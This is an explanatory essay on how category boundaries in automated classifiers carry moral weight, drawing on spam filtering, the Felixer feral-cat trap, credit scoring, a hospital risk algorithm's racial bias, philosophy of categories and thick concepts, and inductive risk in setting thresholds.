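# Morally loaded category boundaries in automated classification

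## When does a classification carry the moral decision?

Automated classification uses software, called a classifier, to sort items into categories. The items may be messages, photographs, plants, loan applicants or people filmed from a drone. Most classifiers do routine work, but some use categories that are tied to a particular treatment: farmers kill weeds, armies may attack combatants, and email providers hide spam. Whoever draws the line between weeds and crops has largely decided which plants die, even if the decision looked technical at the time.

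A category boundary separates what belongs to a category from what does not. It is morally loaded when its placement largely determines how someone or something is treated. Such a boundary rarely comes from a single decision, and the easiest way to find the decisions behind it is to follow an item through a classifier from beginning to end.

### One message, step by step

A shop emails a shoe discount to someone who bought something there two years ago. Before software can classify the email, somebody has to decide what counts as spam. Spam could mean all advertising the recipient did not ask for, or only fraud and bulk mail from strangers. The standard is the rule people intend the classifier to apply, whether written or unspoken.

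Next, human annotators read thousands of old messages and label each one "spam" or "not spam", following the standard as they understand it. Engineers then train the classifier to reproduce those labels. The classifier learns the standard only from these labeled examples, so it also learns an annotator's misreadings.

The history of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that Li Fei-Fei of Stanford developed in 2009, shows how moral judgements can enter a classification at these two early steps. *Ethics and AI Classification* (Brown, 2025) retells it from Kate Crawford's book *Atlas of AI*. The ImageNet team imported its categories from an existing lexical database and paid crowdworkers to match them to pictures, at about fifty images a minute. The categories for people included "alcoholic", "crazy" and several racial slurs. Ten years later, after public criticism, the team asked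 twelve graduate students to flag offensive and sensitive categories, and removed about 56 per cent of the "Person" section. The category "alcoholic" came with the database, and probably nobody had ever judged that a photograph can show its subject to be an alcoholic.

Once trained, the classifier gives each new message a score for how likely the message is to be spam. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for newcomers to machine learning, describes a filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. Suppose the shoe advertisement is the one at 0.51. To turn scores into categories, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a message counts as spam. Both emails count as spam at a threshold of 0.5, but only the first does at 0.95. Changing the threshold therefore changes the advertisement's category, even though the advertisement and what the filter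 has learned stay the same.

The threshold turns the score into an assigned category, which engineers often also call a label. The category then triggers an action. Here, the mail program moves the message to the spam folder, where the recipient may never look.

The filter can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is an item the filter puts in the category that does not belong there by the standard, such as a job offer in the spam folder. A false negative is an item it leaves out that does belong, such as a fraudulent message in the inbox. A filter has good calibration if its scores match the share of items that belong to the category. For example, if it gives 100 messages a score of 0.8 and another 100 a score of 0.3, people who know the standard would find about 80 spam messages in the first group and about 30 in the second. Such a filter still makes errors, and the threshold determines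 which kind.

| Threshold | Legitimate messages hidden (false positives) | Spam delivered (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 110 |

All three rows come from the same scores, which give no reason to prefer one row over another. Google warns against settling on 0.5 merely because it looks natural, since one kind of error may be worse than the other. A simple formula can calculate a threshold from how bad each error is, but a person has to make that judgement. Calibration also depends on what counts as spam. If the email provider decides that advertising from shops the recipient has used before is not spam, some of those 80 messages stop being spam, and the filter's calibration gets worse even though the software has not changed.

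### Three conditions

One image classifier sorts holiday photographs into cats and dogs. Another classifier, which also recognises cats, is part of the Felixer, an Australian device that stands beside a track, uses sensors to detect passing cats and foxes, and squirts poisonous gel onto their fur. The animal licks the gel off and usually dies within hours. The two recognition problems are similar, but the Felixer meets all three conditions that make a category boundary morally loaded, while the photo sorter meets none.

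The first condition is that the action follows from the assigned category with little further thought. A dog filed among the cats stays there until its owner notices and moves it, whereas an armed Felixer fires poison at whatever it classifies as a cat. *The bush turkey among the cats* (Reardon-Smith, 2025), which draws on fieldwork with park rangers, describes how early versions used laser sensors to detect a cat-like shape moving in a cat-like way, and fired on koalas, wallabies, lambs and bush turkeys. Rangers now generally run the device at a new site for several months as a camera only, with the poison switched off, and arm it once it has stopped mistaking other animals for cats. During those months, misclassifying a bush turkey only wastes a photograph. Whether a classification carries the moral decision therefore depends on how the classifier is used, which an inspection of the software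 alone would not reveal.

A classification can also determine the outcome when a human makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German company, scores consumers on how likely they are to repay a loan. A lender turned a woman down after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA. When she asked how the company had calculated her score, it gave her only an outline and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The European Union's highest court, the CJEU (2023), rejected that argument. It relied on a German court's finding that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. The judges held that producing a score is already a decision under EU data protection law when the score plays a determining role in this way.

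Nathan Genicot points out in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) that the same score can be a decision when one bank automatically rejects everybody below a threshold and not a decision when another bank weighs it with other factors, and that the agency producing the score cannot know in advance how every customer will use it. This is a difficulty for a legal rule, but making the answer depend on how the score is used seems about right as an account of where the moral weight lies.

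The second condition is that what belongs in the category depends partly on how its members ought to be treated. Whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog depends on biology, whatever the album's owner plans to do with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, coined the term "unnatural category" for a category whose boundary depends sensitively on the values of whoever draws it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *unnatural categories*, contrasts such categories with the everyday paperclip. People can settle whether an odd object that might be a paperclip is one by trying it on some papers.

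No trial of that sort settles whether a cat is feral. Pet and feral cats are one species, and a single animal can pass from one group to the other during its life. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Threat abatement plan for predation by feral cats 2024* (2024) lists several ways of dividing them: by ownership, by how used to people they are, by way of life, by whether anyone keeps them indoors. These do not line up, since an unsocialised cat may be somebody's farm cat. The plan adopts two categories, pet and feral, with "feral" meaning not formally owned, on the ground that this division matches the different management each group requires. The need for different treatment shaped the boundary. (The division only organises the plan. State and territory law keeps its own definitions.)

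RSPCA Australia, the country's best-known animal welfare charity, objected to a draft of this scheme in *feral cat plan targets the wrong cats*. The draft would count a cat as feral if several households fed and stroked it but nobody owned it, and the charity feared that more of these cats would die as a result. The government did not deny that people feed these cats. The two sides disagreed about what should happen to the cats, but they argued over whether to call them feral.

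Choosing ownership as the test is a value judgement, because tameness or regular feeding would have drawn the line elsewhere and spared different animals. Applying the definition takes no further value judgement, since ownership is a plain fact. The final plan also leaves some room for judgement, since cats living near people should go to a new home where possible and otherwise face what the Commonwealth of Australia calls humane control. A Felixer cannot make that distinction. A pet would set it off as readily as a feral cat, which limits its use near houses, so rangers apply the ownership part of the definition when they choose where to put it.

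The third condition is that the two kinds of error affect different parties. In a photo album, both kinds annoy the same person, who can choose the balance they prefer. With the Felixer, a missed cat goes on to kill small native mammals, while a mistaken firing hits an animal that was just walking past. Pedler, Read and colleagues (2024) tested the device for 30 months in a desert national park in New South Wales, in *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps*. It fired at 292 of 1,144 passing cats. Across 17,425 recorded events, it fired 11 times at something that was neither a cat nor a fox, including nine kangaroos and a tumbleweed.

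The older models had two settings, and the results show what each one cost.

| Setting | Share of passing cats fired at | Share of passing kangaroos fired at |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 20–23% | 0.41% |
| Looser | 40–43% | 2.25% |

The kangaroo percentages are based on nine firings in total, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is as expected. Pedler and colleagues describe the software as a trade-off between hitting cats and sparing other animals. For the first 24 months, the state's parks service allowed only the stricter setting, so the researchers could not make that trade-off themselves.

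The kangaroos in the trial probably came to no harm, since the species tolerates the poison well and an average female would have to swallow about ten doses to have a 50 per cent chance of dying. With a different poison, the same error rate would be much more serious. A newer model with an AI camera fired at 44 per cent of cats and at no other animals, though over a shorter period, so better recognition can reduce the conflict between the two errors. It would not protect a pet cat that had wandered into the park, and the trial, which counted hits by species, would have recorded hitting one as a success.

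The conditions hold to different degrees, and one can hold without the others. A coin-sorting machine acts without further human thought, but a coin's value doesn't depend on anyone's view of what it deserves. Credit scoring plainly meets the first condition and the third, because the lender bears the loss from an unpaid loan and the applicant bears the harm of a wrongful refusal. It meets the second more weakly, because repayment can be observed.

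Moral load is also a narrower idea than bias. Crawford holds that ImageNet contains no neutral categories, and Brown finds her undecided on whether better categories could ever fix the problem. Even if she is right, classifications differ in their consequences, since very little happens to an apple because software labels it an apple, but a great deal may happen to a person labelled a combatant.

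### Weeds, combatants and spam

Camera-guided sprayers and hoes classify the plants in a field and kill the weeds on the spot. Whether a plant counts as a weed depends on what the grower wants from the field. Amaranth is a sacred grain to many Indigenous peoples of the Americas, but it is a weed to a soybean grower in Argentina.

The second category is the combatant. The law of war permits attacks on combatants and forbids attacks on civilians, except while a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting. Some armed forces now use software that proposes targets based on indirect signs, such as a person's movements and contacts. A false positive can lead them to kill someone the law protects, and an enemy fighter the software misses can go on to kill others.

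Unwanted speech is the third case. Email providers and social media companies hide or delete enormous numbers of messages, under standards they have mostly written themselves. These messages range from bulk advertising that hardly anyone would defend to speech that some users find abusive and others consider political argument. The author of a hidden message may never find out that it was hidden.

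Several disciplines bear on the question of where such boundaries should lie. Philosophers have asked whether categories follow nature or human interests, and how much evidence a person needs before acting on a conclusion that might be wrong. Lawyers have worked out who may be attacked in war. Scholars of platform governance study how online companies make and enforce rules for speech. Machine learning researchers build the classifiers and measure their errors. These fields use terms that are hard to reconcile. An engineer counts a strike on a civilian as a false positive, whatever the reasons for it, while a lawyer asks what the attacker knew and could have checked, and may conclude that the same strike was lawful.

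## Can the facts alone settle where the boundary lies?

Examining an item more closely settles many disputes over how to classify it. A chemist, for example, can test whether a white powder is salt. Morally loaded boundaries are harder, because two people can agree on every fact about a case and still classify it differently. Writers who have tried to explain this disagree about how much the facts constrain the choice.

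### Poison and death

Yudkowsky approached the question through the word "poison". Nobody can tell which of hemlock, cyanide, carrots and water are poisons just by looking at them. The difference appears only when a person swallows them, so a poison is roughly a substance that kills people. That definition is too broad, because a ton of carrots dropped on someone's head also kills. Once it is narrowed to substances that disrupt the body's chemistry in small doses, an experiment can identify the poisons, and "poison" looks as factual as "salt".

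The definition still relies on the word "kills". Yudkowsky imagines one poison that makes a kidney wither, and another that destroys nearly all of the brain but leaves enough to keep the body breathing while a hospital feeds it. Both destroy an organ, but Yudkowsky expects people to call the kidney poison dangerous and the brain poison fatal. He argues that they do so because they care far more about brains than about kidneys. People could predict what each poison does without drawing the line there.

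A doctor could record every factual difference between the two victims, including that the person with one kidney goes back to work and the other never wakes, without deciding which loss amounts to death. The answer under American law differs from the one Yudkowsky expects. Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model statute of 1981 that most states have adopted in some form, people are dead only when their breathing and circulation have stopped for good, or when their entire brain, including the brain stem, has permanently stopped working. The victim of the brain poison is still breathing and would be legally alive.

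Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman with severe brain damage whose husband and parents fought in court for years over whether to remove her feeding tube. A DNA test would have shown that she was human, and a scan could show how much of her brain remained. Someone who says that human DNA proves she was a person, or that a ruined cortex proves she was not, is presenting a moral view as a finding. Yudkowsky agrees that anyone judging the case should want to know the state of her brain. But no test can settle whether she was a person until people agree on which facts are relevant, and that is a moral question. People draw and redraw such categories by moral argument. Yudkowsky calls them unnatural, but he does not mean that they are worthless or that any answer is as good as another.

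### What categories are for

Zack Davis, who writes on the same online forum as Yudkowsky, begins his argument with how words help people make predictions. If someone on a boat shouts "dolphin!", a passenger who hasn't seen the animal can expect it to have fins and a tail and to come up for air. One word can replace a long description because those properties tend to occur together, and nobody can choose whether they do.

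Davis illustrates the point with a guessing game. Someone picks a whole number from 1 to 8 at random, and a player guesses it. The penalty is the square of the gap between the guess and the number. With no information, the best guess is the average, 4.5, and the penalty averages 5.25. A player who learns that the number is even should guess 5, the average of 2, 4, 6 and 8, but the penalty still averages 5. A player who learns that the number is small (4 or less) should guess 2.5, which lowers the average penalty to 1.25. Both hints rule out half the numbers, but "small" is more useful than "even" because the small numbers are closer together.

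If the player had to arrange that many people in pairs, "even" would be the better hint. So the purpose determines what people need to predict, and the facts determine which categories predict it well. In this sense, Davis accepts that "poison" reflects human concerns. Chocolate contains a substance that people tolerate but that can kill a dog, and a chemist who cared about neither species would have no reason to group that substance with cyanide.

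Davis objects to redrawing a category for reasons that have nothing to do with what it helps people predict. A cartographer may leave mountains off a political map, but should not leave Everest off a map of mountains because their sister died climbing it. Likewise, someone may decline to call a pill poison because it is harmless, but should not do so because its manufacturer might sue.

People can also have a bad financial motive for moving a category boundary. Davis imagines a factory whose classifier separates blue, egg-shaped objects, which contain a valuable metal, from red cubes, which do not. A drill then opens every object classified as a blue egg. The factory pays its supplier twice as much for blue eggs as for red cubes, based on the classifier's counts. A programmer with a stake in the supplier could widen the "blue egg" category to include a few red cubes and defend the change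 by saying that a definition cannot be false. The drill would still wear out faster, and the factory would pay for metal it never received. Davis sees no practical difference between lying about a certain share of the objects and adopting a category that misdescribes the same share. An email provider that classified a rival's newsletters as spam would be doing much the same thing.

Davis accepts in *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context* (2020) that a redefinition need not deceive anyone if everybody knows about it. People sometimes count ice as water and sometimes do not, and a speaker who asked for water and got ice can explain which sense they meant. But Davis complains that people in heated disputes often refuse to allow that kind of clarification.

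### Whales and borders

Davis was replying to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. In *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories*, Alexander (2014) imagines a time traveller telling King Solomon that whales are not fish. Solomon's word *dag* covers finned creatures that swim in the sea. He needs to decide which ministry should manage whaling, and the ministry for *dag* has the ships. He can accept everything the traveller teaches him about genes and the tiny hairs on a whale's skin without having been wrong about *dag*. Alexander argues that there are facts about each property of a whale, but no further fact about whether it is a fish.

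Alexander compares categories to national borders. A committee dividing a territory between two states could draw a perfect circle around one town. The border would be stupid, because it would serve almost nobody's aims, but it would not be false. Alexander uses this argument to defend classifying transgender people by the gender they identify with, partly because doing so can relieve severe distress. Davis rejects this use of the argument. A general theory of categories cannot decide that controversy, but we can compare the two writers' general claims about categories.

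Alexander and Davis disagree less than they seem to. In a note that Davis dates to December 2019, Alexander warns against defining words carelessly, because a bad definition can confuse people or help someone deceive them, and because the things being classified usually leave only a few plausible boundaries. Davis does not believe every word has a single correct boundary. Dolphins resemble fish in shape and habitat, and they resemble other mammals in ancestry, so a sailor and a biologist can both have good categories. Solomon's *dag* even passes Davis's test, since people can use it to predict correctly that whalers will need boats.

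The remaining dispute is whether a label's benefits can be a reason to draw its boundary in a particular place. Alexander thinks they can, and would accept an odd-looking boundary if it saved someone's life. Davis replies that such a label makes predictions worse and often achieves its benefit by misleading somebody. Yet Davis also considers campaigners who want poor meat substitutes to count as "meat" because this might spare animals from suffering, and admits having no proof that they are wrong.

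A label that triggers an action both describes a thing and determines how people treat it, as "feral" does for cats under the Australian plan. Each writer is more convincing about one of these functions. No prediction can determine which cats a government should kill, so the government has to consider the expected benefits and harms when it decides. But Davis's warning applies as soon as someone reads the label as a description. People who hear that rangers killed a hundred feral cats will probably picture wild hunters, although some of the animals may have been tame, because the plan's test is ownership. Calling the category "unowned" would remove most of that confusion without moving the boundary.

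Solomon's decision would also get harder to reverse as ships, budgets and records came to depend on it. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), describe classifications as infrastructure, which people rely on and barely notice while it works. One of their cases is apartheid South Africa, where the state assigned every person to a race that determined where they could live and whom they could marry. Officials considered appearance, descent and social acceptance, which did not always agree, and members of the same family could end up in different categories. Unlike Solomon, who chose a category for his own use, these officials chose categories that other people had to live under.

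### Words that describe and judge

In some words, fact and judgement are hard to separate. Calling an act selfish criticises it, but also describes it, since a selfish act must put the person's own interests ahead of other people's. Philosophers call such concepts thick, a term from Bernard Williams, and contrast them with thin ones such as "good" and "wrong", which describe little.

Thick concepts seem to offer a route from facts to values. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who admits that a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect must also admit that it is rude. If rude remarks are bad in some way, a criticism then follows from a plain fact. Pekka Väyrynen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, gives a common reply that uses the word "lewd". By the same reasoning, anyone who recognises an overt sexual display would have to condemn it as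 lewd, yet many people see nothing wrong with such displays. The reply may not defeat Foot, because a word can still apply when someone declines to use it. But a moderator who has to label posts "lewd" for a website can be in the position it describes, recognising what is in a picture while rejecting the sexual morality behind the label.

John McDowell argued that "cruel" cannot be split into a neutral description and an attitude of disapproval. If he is right, an engineer cannot give a classifier only the description. McDowell reasoned that if the split were possible, outsiders who had learned the description could predict which new acts a community would call cruel without understanding what the community disapproved of. He thought they would fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* gives examples from Margaret Little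 that make this plausible. It can be cruel to kick a dog, to mock someone who is easily hurt, or to leave a friend off a party invitation list, but a doctor who causes pain with a spinal tap is not being cruel. It is difficult to say what the cruel acts have in common without using the word "cruel".

Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka think a term's description and evaluation can be separate even if the outsiders can't pick out what the term applies to. On their analysis, a just distribution is one that is good because of certain features it has as a distribution, but the meaning of "just" doesn't specify which features. So nobody can pick out the just distributions without a view about what makes a distribution good.

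McDowell, Elstein and Hurka therefore agree that values help determine which cases a thick word covers. If they are right, a list of neutral features might match a community's use of "cruel" or "abusive" on familiar cases but fail on an unfamiliar one. But the evidence for this is weaker than Little's examples suggest. Väyrynen points out that it may be equally impossible to say what all pains have in common without using the concept of pain, and "pain" is plausibly a descriptive word. Successfully predicting a community's verdicts from neutral similarities alone would also be strong evidence against McDowell.

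### A vehicle in the park

Ordinary descriptive words can also have unclear boundaries. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) considered a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but he asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He concluded that a general word has a core of clear cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones.

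In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of rules open texture and traced it to two limits on rule-makers. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not fully worked out their own aims. A council that wanted a peaceful park may never have considered whether peace matters more than the pleasure children get from an electric toy car. When a toy car turns up, somebody has to choose between the two, because the council never did and studying the word "vehicle" more closely will not settle the question.

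In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) attacked the idea that words have a secure core of meaning. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in a park as a war memorial. In ordinary conversation, everyone would call the truck a vehicle. But according to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller doubted that it counted as one under a rule banning vehicles from the park, and thought nobody could tell without asking what the rule was for. Critics of Hart, whose argument appears in Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020*, warn that an official who relied on typical features instead of purpose might reach absurd results, such as allowing helicopters to land in the park and banning wheelchairs.

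Hart had already cautioned against making too much of such cases, because most applications of a law are clear enough for people to follow it without help. This seems right, and it holds for many automated classifiers too. A message that tries to steal a bank password, for example, is spam by almost anyone's standard. Fuller went much further and maintained, in Schauer's summary, that the language of a rule could never determine an outcome by itself. The truck memorial is only one unusual example, so it is weak support for such a general claim, but it is a useful warning for anyone who automates a rule. A camera trained to recognise trucks at the park gate would report the memorial as a violation, even though a park keeper would not.

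### Three kinds of doubtful case

Cases can be doubtful for different reasons, and how to resolve the doubt depends on the reason. Three imaginary animals near the edge of an Australian national park illustrate this.

A camera takes a blurred picture at night of an animal that could be a cat or a fox. The standard for telling them apart is clear, but the picture doesn't show enough detail to apply it, so a sharper one would end the doubt.

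Another animal is certainly a cat, but its microchip names an owner who moved away two years ago and left it behind. The rangers know this, and they agree that a feral cat is one that nobody formally owns. Their standard is vague, though, because nobody has specified whether an out-of-date registration counts as formal ownership. Astronomers were in a similar position with Pluto. They already knew a good deal about its size and orbit when they voted in 2006 on a definition of "planet" that excluded it, and more precise measurements would not have settled which definition to adopt.

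The last animal is the kind of cat that the government and RSPCA Australia argued over. Four households look after it, but none owns it. Both sides know the facts, and each has a standard that gives a clear answer, but they disagree about which standard to use.

One way to tell these situations apart is to imagine giving several judges a complete record of the facts. If their doubts disappear, they were missing facts. If individual judges still hesitate, or would accept either answer, the standard is vague. If the judges are each confident but contradict one another, they disagree about the standard.

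A classifier's score does not show why a case is doubtful. Software trained on human labels could give all three animals a score of 0.5 for "feral cat". Engineers usually respond by collecting more data, which is sensible for the blurred photograph. For the abandoned cat, extra labels would only record how more annotators read an undefined phrase. For the cat with four households, labels from another ten thousand annotators would show very precisely how many people side with the government. Training the software on the majority's answer would then make it classify such cats with confidence, but would not settle whether the majority was right.

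More data can sometimes narrow what looks like a disagreement about standards. If research showed that well-fed cats rarely kill native mammals, some officials might change their minds about the shared cat because they had been missing that fact. The research would not change the mind of someone who thinks that a tame cat's life outweighs the lives of the animals it kills. If a standard is vague, someone needs to make it more precise, for instance by ruling that a registration lapses after a year. If people disagree about the standard itself, they need argument, compromise, or a decision by someone with the authority to make one.

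Many real cases combine these problems. In the dispute over Terri Schiavo, doctors gave conflicting evidence about whether she had any awareness left, and her family disagreed about whether it was right to let her die. An autopsy later found severe and irreversible brain damage, which settled much of the medical question. Her parents still believed that removing her feeding tube had been wrong.

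## Where do values enter when a classifier is built?

A standard may be vague or contested, but software can only calculate something definite. The people who build a classifier make the standard definite through a series of choices about data, labels and settings, and each choice can change whom the classifier helps or harms.

### From patients' needs to patients' bills

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra appointments and more attention from nurses. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial algorithm. They had rare access to its inputs and scores, along with the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic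 hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were in the top 3 per cent, and asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

The hospital wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to predict because it means comparing how each person would fare with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the sickest patients benefit most, and look for need instead. Need has no single measure, so the manufacturer trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year, which insurers record anyway. Both substitutions were defensible, since sicker people tend to cost more and the programme existed partly to save money.

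The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 and White patients' care $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year on average. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty getting to a doctor, lower trust in medicine and discrimination.

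The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. In another experiment, which is a better guide to what a builder could achieve, they trained three new algorithms on the same data and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each algorithm ranked highest.

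| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital has a reason to prefer the first row if it mainly wants to cut its bills, or the last row if it mainly wants to treat illness. Even the last row uses a proxy for illness, since a count of conditions ignores their severity.

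The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost, as the researchers suggested, reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

Other researchers have since worked on similar algorithms. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes two ways to adjust what the US government pays private Medicare insurers. In data from more than 4.3 million people, both methods met targets for fairer payment without predicting less accurately. In *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, Obermeyer (2025) told Congress that many AI devices authorised by the Food and Drug Administration come with little information about calibration, bias or performance in real use. He wants the agency to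 test each tool's predictions on new, representative data. That would help, but the 2019 algorithm could have passed such a test if the examiners had checked only how well it predicted costs.

### Leaving race out

Builders also decide which features, or pieces of information about each item, a classifier may use. The manufacturer had left out race, and the researchers left it out of their three new algorithms too. The Black share of the top group still ranged from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent across the three, so omitting race did not determine the group's racial makeup.

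*Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, by Stoyanovich and Wood, assigns students an essay in which Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus discuss the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. An algorithm that advises on parole may ignore ethnic origin but still count previous offences, a number that partly reflects racial bias in policing. Builders who remove every feature affected by such bias may have nothing left to predict with, but if they keep some, they have to decide how much unfairness to accept for the sake of accuracy. A spam filter might catch more fraud by treating every message in a certain language as suspicious, but it would also flag messages from honest people who write in that language.

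### How sure is sure enough?

Many categories have no bill or medical record that could supply the label, so human annotators have to judge each example, often without being certain. Rudner (1953) described a similar problem in science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He argued that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

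Rudner was writing about the moment when a scientist reaches a conclusion. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that the same problem arises much earlier, including when scientists classify their data. In a study published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then looked for liver tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results. Pathologists classified the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time.

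A pathologist who treats every doubtful growth as harmless will report few false positives but will miss some cancers. Dioxin will then look safer than it is, and regulators may allow too much of it. A pathologist who treats every doubtful growth as cancer makes the opposite mistake more often, and industry may pay for controls that nobody needs. The slides cannot show which mistake is worse. (After the 1990 review, the state of Maine relaxed its rules.)

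One remedy is to hide from the pathologists which rats received dioxin. If their errors fall equally on treated and untreated rats, the difference between the groups stays roughly right. Douglas supports this but points out that it couldn't fully work here. High doses had visibly damaged the livers, and most of the doubtful growths were on those slides, so the pathologists could foresee the effect of favouring either diagnosis. Values can help determine how much evidence is enough, but they are not evidence, so Douglas does not think anyone is entitled to classify a growth as a tumour because they want stricter rules.

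### Instructions and votes

The seven pathologists who reviewed the slides in 1990 used a new classification system that was supposed to make the work clearer. They still disagreed, so they classified each slide by majority vote.

Builders of classifiers often merge annotators' opinions by majority vote. If three out of seven annotators call a post abusive, it gets the label "not abusive", the same as a post that nobody objected to. If the builder instead decides that two objections are enough, the post gets the label "abusive". The builder could also record the share of objections, about 0.43, so that the classifier can learn from the disagreement. Each rule favours a different kind of error, and the choice of rule can change thousands of labels even if every annotator's judgement stays the same.

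Sheth, Shalin and Kursuncu (2021), in *Defining and Detecting Toxicity on Social Media*, complain that a few annotators usually settle such disagreements by voting, while nobody studies why they disagreed. Sometimes the reason is cultural. North American teenagers use language among friends that many adults find offensive, so a panel of adults could outvote the one person who understands the conversation. (A method called jury learning lets the operator choose whose votes count.)

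Clearer instructions may reduce disagreement, but whoever writes them has to decide where the boundary goes. "Toxic" might mean an attack on someone's identity, or any disruptive behaviour in an online game. Builders increasingly give such instructions to language models, which can label posts far more cheaply than people. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested how well nine of these models follow a definition. Each model first classified posts given only the category's name, then did so again with definitions and examples added. The additions corrected only 34.8 per cent of the original errors.

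The researchers also gave the models a definition from a different dataset. The models' answers shifted, but their stated confidence did not fall, so a builder can't take high confidence as a sign that a model is applying the intended standard. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow definitions more closely.

### Can the builder just report a probability?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should report how probable hypotheses are rather than accept or reject them. Suppose that tests on a sample suggest a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The doctor should demand more certainty, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe may serve one of them badly. If the scientist instead reports the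 probability that the batch is safe, the doctor and the vet can each weigh the consequences.

Rudner anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.98 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.98, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but listed the objection among several difficulties that might be fatal to the whole proposal. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments, on the grounds that they have to make value judgements for practical reasons.

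A classifier that outputs a score looks much like Jeffrey's ideal scientist. The same spam score could go to a newspaper, which can't risk losing a tip from a stranger, and to a school, which worries more about fraud. Each could set its own threshold, which leaves the builder with one fewer value judgement to make.

The score still depends on the earlier judgements, because it is always the probability or amount of something the builder chose when choosing the labels. For example, the hospital could not have fixed its programme by moving the cut-off. Obermeyer and colleagues' simulation raised the share of Black patients at every cut-off they tested above the 50th percentile.

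Somebody also has to decide whether the scores are good enough to use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the idea of inductive risk to a contest in which researchers tried to predict people's life outcomes and did poorly. If readers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are unpredictable, governments may miss a chance to target help better. The opposite mistake may lead governments to waste money on software that harms the people it should benefit.

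### Calculating the threshold

Whoever sets the threshold can start with a short calculation. Let p be the probability that an item belongs to the category. Let C_FP be the loss from a false positive and C_FN the loss from a false negative, and assume that correct decisions cause no loss.

Acting on the item is a mistake only if it does not belong, which has probability 1 − p. The expected cost of acting is therefore (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the item alone is a mistake only if it does belong, so the expected cost of doing that is p × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when

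(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If hiding a genuine message is ten times as bad as delivering spam, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. If delivering spam is ten times as bad as hiding a genuine message, it is 1/11, or about 0.09.

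Jeffrey reasons in the same way about a skater who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. If getting wet is as bad as skating is good, the skater should go. If getting wet were five times as bad, the formula would put the threshold at 5/6, or about 0.83. The skater's confidence is only 0.8, so staying on the bank would be better. The threshold depends only on how bad getting wet is relative to how good skating is, so neither needs an absolute value.

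The formula can also be used to work out the value judgement implied by an existing threshold. A company that hides every message scored above 0.8 is acting as if a false positive were four times as bad as a false negative, even if nobody there has discussed it. But a percentile cut-off like the hospital's selects 3 per cent of patients however many are seriously ill, so the value judgement lies in how many places the hospital decides to pay for.

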